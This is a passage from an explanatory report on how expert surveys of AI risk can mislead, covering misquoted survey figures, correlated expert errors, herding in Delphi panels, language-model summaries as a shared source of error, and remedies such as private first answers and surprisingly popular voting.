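times that of the first, which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error has grown tenfold in one case and by 55% in the other.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that several of the most alarming predictions assume conditions developers can easily avoid, like the first, in which they throw away their real data. They consider some milder harms more likely and think researchers have neglected them. They are arguing a position, and Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 study, so their paper is not a neutral verdict on the field. The paper also compares definitions without tracing who copied the claim from whom. Still, it gives an auditor good reason to mark "model collapse will stop AI progress" as not checkable until the expert explains which kind of collapse they mean and what data they expect developers to keep.

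### "Half of AI researchers"

Survey results can change as people repeat them, even when the survey itself was sound. In 2023, campaigners for AI safety often said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, and it lost several qualifications on the way:

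| Popular version | Survey |
|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers | Half of the respondents to one question, who numbered about 160. Of roughly 4,300 researchers invited to the survey, 738 replied |
| Human extinction | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
| At least 10% | A median of 10% when the question specified a failure to control AI, but 5% when it covered AI advances in general |

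The last difference matters most. Extinction or disempowerment through any advance in AI includes the same outcome through a failure of control, so it must be at least as likely. But respondents gave the broader outcome half the probability of the narrower one. Their answers evidently depended on the wording or on who answered each question. A campaigner who picked the broader question would have had to say "at least 5%".

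The popular version exaggerated a real result. In the group's much larger 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Similar shortening can also make experts look less worried than they are. For example, 3.4% of respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, which someone could shorten to "only 3% of researchers worry about extinction".

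### Votes reported as probabilities

LEAP's organisers themselves misreported a result when they described a forecast of panellists' votes as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In December 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, analysed the error and pointed out that a footnote in the report described a third question, about the probability that panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

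An example adapted from titotal's shows how much this matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The expected share of votes is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If it had penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. An expert who had the same opinion of the panel but answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

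But readers can't apply this correction to the published average, because they don't know which question people thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Some of the answers behind the 23% were probably ordinary probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the question. They argued that a forecast of votes can be scored and rewarded, whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". They also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the report as a whole, but thought LEAP should also have asked experts directly how likely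 the rapid scenario was. That seems right, since most readers want to know what the experts themselves expect from AI.

Shortening a report can mislead readers even if every number is correct. The institute's post about LEAP's fifth wave described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on AI forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat a benchmark set by superforecasters was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. As Good Judgment points out, the full report adds that many forecasters thought the test favoured AI. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions concerned data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and new AI systems got a try every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck. The post mentioned disagreement about the significance of such a win but left out these reasons. An early date from someone who expects a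 lucky win is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

Corrections tend to reach fewer people than the original mistake. Zollman describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor that explains why without assuming that anyone prefers falsehoods. A surprising claim interests almost everyone, but its correction interests only those who already know the claim, so fewer people pass the correction on. Someone who read the "23% chance" in November 2025 and never returned to the report would have had no reason to look for the new wording, and could still be quoting the old one in good faith.

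## Do group procedures correct shared errors or strengthen them?

Survey organisers usually take the mean or median of experts' answers, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose each expert's error has two parts, one specific to that expert and one shared by the whole panel. Adding experts shrinks the first part of the average error towards zero but does not change the second.

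Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, ρ. If each expert's error has variance σ², the variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

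For m independent experts, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nobody has measured how far the errors of the Delphi study's 272 experts are correlated, so the values of ρ here are only illustrations:

| Experts | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
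| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how large the panel is. Organisers who already have 50 experts would therefore gain much more from adding people with different sources and training than from adding another 200 of the same kind. But *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) reports that most mathematical methods for combining judgements assume that the experts are independent.

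Correlations between real experts' forecasts can be high. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. The formula requires the correlation between errors, and the 0.60 figure can't be used for that because forecasts also correlate when everyone is right.

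Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, came closer by checking whether experts erred in the same direction on questions with known answers. In a panel of eight for a nuclear safety study, all eight were too low on 8 of 23 questions and all eight were too high on another two. If they had erred independently, each as often in each direction as before, one would expect a unanimous error on fewer than one question. The average correlation was about 0.55, which would make the eight experts worth fewer than two independent ones. (This is rough, because the correlation ignores the size of the errors.)

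Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels they tested, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But the panels where they found dependence tended to have more test questions, so some of the others may have had too few questions to reveal it.

Shared error can also make a confidence interval too narrow. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities if nothing changes, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the same experts and recalculating the average. The interval reflects how much the average depends on which experts took part, but not any error they all share, because that error would be in every sample. If 100 experts had rated this risk and their errors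 correlated at 0.1, an interval that allowed for the shared error would run from about 5% to 38%.

### What happens when people see one another's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with one another.

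When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. These two results fit together through an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the estimates.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 40, 60 and 80. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 55, 60 and 65. The average squared error of the individuals falls from 1,867 to 1,617, but the group's mean is still 60, so anyone relying on the mean has gained nothing. An outsider who saw only the second set of guesses would think the answer was very unlikely to be 100.

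In a similar result from Zurich, the true value ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates, and students who had seen other people's estimates became more confident than those who had not.

The students' first estimates already shared an error. The median was too low on all six questions, and by more than half on three. Exchanging estimates at random does not remove this common tendency to underestimate large quantities, according to Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) in *Crowd control*. They tested countering it by choosing which estimates people see, but an organiser can do that only by knowing the direction of the bias beforehand, and nobody knows it for AI catastrophe. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, ordinary exchange in a biased group concentrates estimates more tightly around the wrong answer, which people can mistake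 for agreement on the right one.

Other experiments have found that social influence improves group estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes some of the conflict between findings to differences in how the first estimates are distributed. In the Zurich data, for example, the median guess for the number of assaults in Switzerland was 4,000 and the true figure was 9,272, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 135,051. Students who saw such inflated means raised their estimates, which partly offset their tendency to guess too low. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains a slight fall in group error among those who saw averages.

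Feedback that contains only numbers can also help if the people who know most keep their answers while the others move towards them. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* cites earlier research in which experts with more knowledge changed their answers less between rounds. But Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise, so the group may follow the wrong people.

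### What happens when people see reasons or facts

RAND, the American research organisation that developed the Delphi method, reported encouraging early results. In its *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), opinions converged over successive rounds, mostly between the first and second, and accuracy rose where the researchers could check it. Feedback between rounds may have helped, but people may also do better just because they think again.

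An experiment in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996) compared three ways of revising a forecast. Participants made their forecasts a second time after receiving no feedback, statistics on the group's forecasts, or other members' reasons. Accuracy improved in all three conditions, so at least part of the gain from a second round does not require a group. Participants who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but the changes they made tended to be improvements.

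Giving people a fact seems to work better still. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) asked groups 20 general knowledge questions and tested two additions to the usual feedback, the median and quartiles of the group's answers. Telling people where their answers ranked in the group brought no improvement. Adding a relevant fact made people change more answers and significantly improved accuracy. A fact can move the whole group towards the truth, even when all its members' first answers were too high or all were too low, because it can add information that a summary of their answers doesn't contain.

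The Delphi method has a good record overall. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a review of the experiments, counts 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual answers, two in which they were less accurate and two ties. Delphi groups also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two, but they did not beat other structured methods. The review cautions against generalising because laboratory versions differ from the original method, for example in how much the panellists know. Most of these tests also used questions whose answers could be looked up or would soon be known, so at least some participants probably had useful knowledge to pass on. It is much less certain that participants would have such knowledge about a catastrophe that has never happened.

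In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues showed 252 people between 6 and 18 answers, each with a reason, to each of ten forecasting questions. They found no sign that the larger sets overloaded anyone. But among people shown 18 answers, those who saw varied reasons rated the work about 7 points harder on a 100-point scale than those who saw the same two arguments reworded. An organiser who reduces the variety to make the task easier would remove what is most likely to correct a shared error.

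### Feedback in the MIT-led Delphi study

Between rounds, the Delphi study's experts saw histograms of the ratings as well as the comments and summaries. Histograms were a sensible choice. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* describes an experiment in which people followed a group's average substantially more than a list of the individual estimates behind it. A histogram is closer to the list, and it also shows a panellist with an unusual view whether anyone else shares it.

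In the later rounds, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This saved time and probably kept first judgments from being swayed by the group, but it makes an unchanged rating hard to interpret. The expert may have read the comments and rejected them, or may have clicked through without reading them. The study also had no comparison group that rated the risks again without feedback, so any change between rounds could have come from second thoughts, the comments or two months of news.

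Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Belton and colleagues cite evidence that when many people leave a Delphi study, dissenters are more likely to be among them. An auditor could check for this by comparing the first-round ratings of the 58 experts who left with those of the experts who stayed. If the ratings differed, some of the agreement in the final round would be due to departures rather than persuasion.

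The study did not require agreement on severity, and Saeri and colleagues say the method "exposes rather than resolves" the large disagreements over the most extreme harms. For vulnerability and responsibility, they defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% falling exactly on it. They found consensus for 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3, and concluded that experts agree most on who is highly vulnerable.

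Some of that difference may come from the scale. If the median is 5, the highest rating, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, so the 60% rule is already nearly met. A median of 3 can occur when only a fifth of the experts chose 3, with the rest spread evenly over the other four ratings. But the 90% rule is easier to meet when the median is 3, because ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are all close to 3, while only 4 and 5 are close to 5. Calculating the net effect would require the full distributions. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reports a comparison in which a five-point scale produced the least consensus and a nine-point scale the most, so the number of points on a scale can also determine whether a panel appears to agree.

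### Debates that changed few minds

Feedback doesn't always produce herding. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters had months to exchange arguments and still disagreed at the end. Some participants later complained that much of the discussion was careless, that only about a third of one group took part in it, and that 59 questions were too many to debate properly. Lack of effort might explain why so few people changed their minds.

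The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration in 2023 makes that explanation less likely. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to something outside the project, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

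The participants' persistent disagreement is better than false agreement, but it doesn't mean that all 22 formed their opinions independently. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the Effective Altruism community had referred the worried participants, and nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. If members of each side mostly share sources and habits of thought, the project may have contained little more than two independent opinions. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate in a mixed group that protects minority views. The collaboration's group was mixed, but few opinions changed, so it provides little evidence about whether such changes would have been improvements.

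People who disagree on one question can make the same mistake on another. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the tournament's debates did not correct the error.

In the collaboration, one of the most informative future developments for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to peers' views is reasonable if those peers will have seen new evidence. But survey organisers should worry that, if peers are also watching one another, a small change could spread through the group with little evidence behind it.

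### Estimates that the survey supplies

Experts can also share an error because they all read the same questionnaire. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed earlier estimates from seven sources: 5%, 10%, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Critics noted that four of the seven were 5% and suggested that the specialists had stayed close to that figure. This is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a number one has just seen.

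The specialists' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, which fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it. Some of the earlier estimates came from surveys of similar people, so similar answers would be expected anyway. The superforecasters saw the same list and gave a median of 0.38%. The direction of any effect is also unclear. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above the 10% in the documentation. If so, the list lowered the highest estimates.

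The effect on the public was far larger. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, which differ by a factor of about 750,000. The versions showed different example probabilities, and one asked for percentages while the other asked for odds, so either difference could be responsible. Experts have presumably thought about the subject more and would change their estimates less, but they might still change them. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* discusses the idea that people move further towards a summary figure when they find it credible, and experts find few figures more credible than other experts' estimates.

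Organisers could easily measure the effect of the earlier estimates by showing them to only a random half of the panel. Any difference between the two halves' answers would show how much of the result came from the questionnaire.

### Language models as a common source

When a language model summarises comments for a whole panel, its summary becomes a new shared source. If the summary leaves out an objection or changes "may" to "will", every panellist who relies on it receives the same mistake. At least one expert on a Delphi panel replied to such a summary, apparently mistaking it for a colleague's comment.

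Even a modest shared error can matter in a large panel. Suppose the errors of the 272 experts correlate at 0.1, so that a tenth of their variance is shared, and a faulty summary then adds another shared error with the same variance as the existing shared part. The correlation rises to 0.18, the effective number of experts falls from 9.7 to 5.4, and the variance of the panel's average error almost doubles.

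A good summary might instead draw attention to one well-informed comment that most people would otherwise have skipped, and so correct a mistake that the rest of the panel shared. Saeri and colleagues reviewed the output of their language models, and panellists could read the original comments below the summaries. Both are safeguards, although busy people may read only the summary. The study can't show whether the summaries helped or did harm, because it did not randomly assign some experts to see only the comments.

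Experts may also use a language model to draft their comments. If fifty people ask the same few models why AI is dangerous, their rationales may contain the same arguments and examples, and perhaps the same invented reference. A coder would record a shared argument as a reason given by fifty people, even if most of them had only accepted a fluent suggestion.

Banning respondents from using language models would be hard to enforce and would burden experts who write in a second language. It would be more practical to ask respondents whether a model suggested any of their reasons or only improved the wording. Organisers could also have two models from different companies summarise the responses separately and ask a person to look into every difference. This check would miss mistakes that both models make, and such mistakes are quite possible when the models have learned from much of the same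 text.

### Which remedies are worth their cost?

The easiest protection is to collect each respondent's private answer before showing them anyone else's. This prevents an information cascade from starting in the first round and provides a baseline for measuring later changes. The Delphi study and the tournament both did this. Organisers should publish the first answers alongside the final ones so that readers can tell whether a panel agreed from the beginning or came to agree during the survey. Even first answers may not be independent of each other, however, because respondents may have been reading the same reports for years.

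Asking experts for the source and date of their most important piece of evidence would add perhaps a minute per question. There is no good evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate, but it would make an audit much easier by showing whether a claim was already out of date and how many respondents relied on the same paper. Some experts would leave the answer blank or search for a respectable reference afterwards, so organisers should accept "personal experience" and "I don't remember" as answers.

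A shared evidence file is a short, dated collection of findings that every respondent reads. The best argument for using one is the experiment by Dalkey and colleagues, in which giving respondents a relevant fact improved their accuracy but giving them more statistics about the group did not. The Delphi panellist who thought that models treat all prompts identically could have learned from such a file about the research on making models give some instructions priority.

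A file can itself introduce a shared error, just as LEAP's organisers gave every respondent the same outdated figure for AI-assisted work. A file with no false statements can still mislead if its sources are one-sided, for example if it includes the paper on scoring and sudden jumps in AI ability but none of the replies to it. A file therefore helps only if it is more accurate and better balanced than what the panel already believes.

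Organisers can reduce the danger by collecting first answers before they release the file, and by having a researcher who is worried about AI risk and one who is sceptical of it compile the file together. They can also withhold each disputed item from a random part of the panel to see how much it changes the answers. These steps take staff time, and organisers need to check a file on AI again just before each survey opens. The work seems justified for a question that hundreds of experts will answer, but for a small survey, a bad file would probably be worse than no file.

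Another useful question is what would change the respondent's mind. The adversarial collaboration's organisers illustrate a good answer with a worried participant who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. The participant sees a 20% chance of some development by 2030 that would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%. The numbers are consistent, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

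An auditor can check this arithmetic now, and in 2030 can check whether the participant changed the estimate as promised. But good questions of this kind are hard to find. One of the best in the collaboration would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. People may also misjudge how they would react.

"Surprisingly popular" voting is the only one of these remedies designed to let an informed minority overrule a mistaken majority. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy introduced it in 2017. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer, and the winner is the answer that more people choose than the group predicted. Suppose a panel is asked whether scoring explains every sudden jump in AI ability:

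| Answer | Share who chose it | Average prediction of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 80% |
| No | 35% | 20% |

The method picks "no", although most people said "yes". It works when people who know the right answer also know that the mistake is common, while those who make the mistake expect nearly everyone to agree with them. In tests on subjects such as American state capitals and general knowledge, it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

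It would suit factual claims in rationales, where some respondents have read the relevant paper and others haven't. It would work much less well for the probability of catastrophe, because there may be no informed minority, and a minority with unusual opinions can look just like an informed one. Organisers would also have to word the extra question very carefully, because some of LEAP's panellists confused a forecast of other people's votes with the probability of an event.

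The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines several of these steps. Experts research a question and answer it privately, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons with a facilitator, and then answer privately again. The organiser averages the second answers without asking for consensus. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Combined judgements almost always beat those of individuals. Discussion improved both, partly by removing ambiguities in the questions.

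That last benefit would have been useful in the Delphi study, where it was unclear whether the threshold for catastrophic losses applied to one year or to all five. A ten-minute discussion could have settled this before anyone gave a final rating. But a facilitator can manage only small groups, so having 272 experts discuss 24 risks would take many meetings. Organisers could reduce the number by discussing only the few questions where first answers or interpretations differ most. They should also keep the groups separate, so that a mistake that spreads in one doesn't reach the others.

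The most labor-intensive model comes from climate science. Since 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has asked the scientists who write its assessments to provide a traceable account of each key finding, describing the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. A reader who doubts a sentence in the summary can follow references back to the chapter and then to the studies. This process takes hundreds of authors several years, and by then many findings about AI would be out of date. Survey organizers could use the same format for only the five or ten claims that most influence their results, and revise those accounts with each wave.

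An account of experts' reasons should adapt the IPCC's confidence scale before using it, because confidence on that scale rises with both the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement. If experts agree because they all read the same paper, or the same summary of it, their agreement adds nothing to the paper's evidence, and the account should count that evidence only once.
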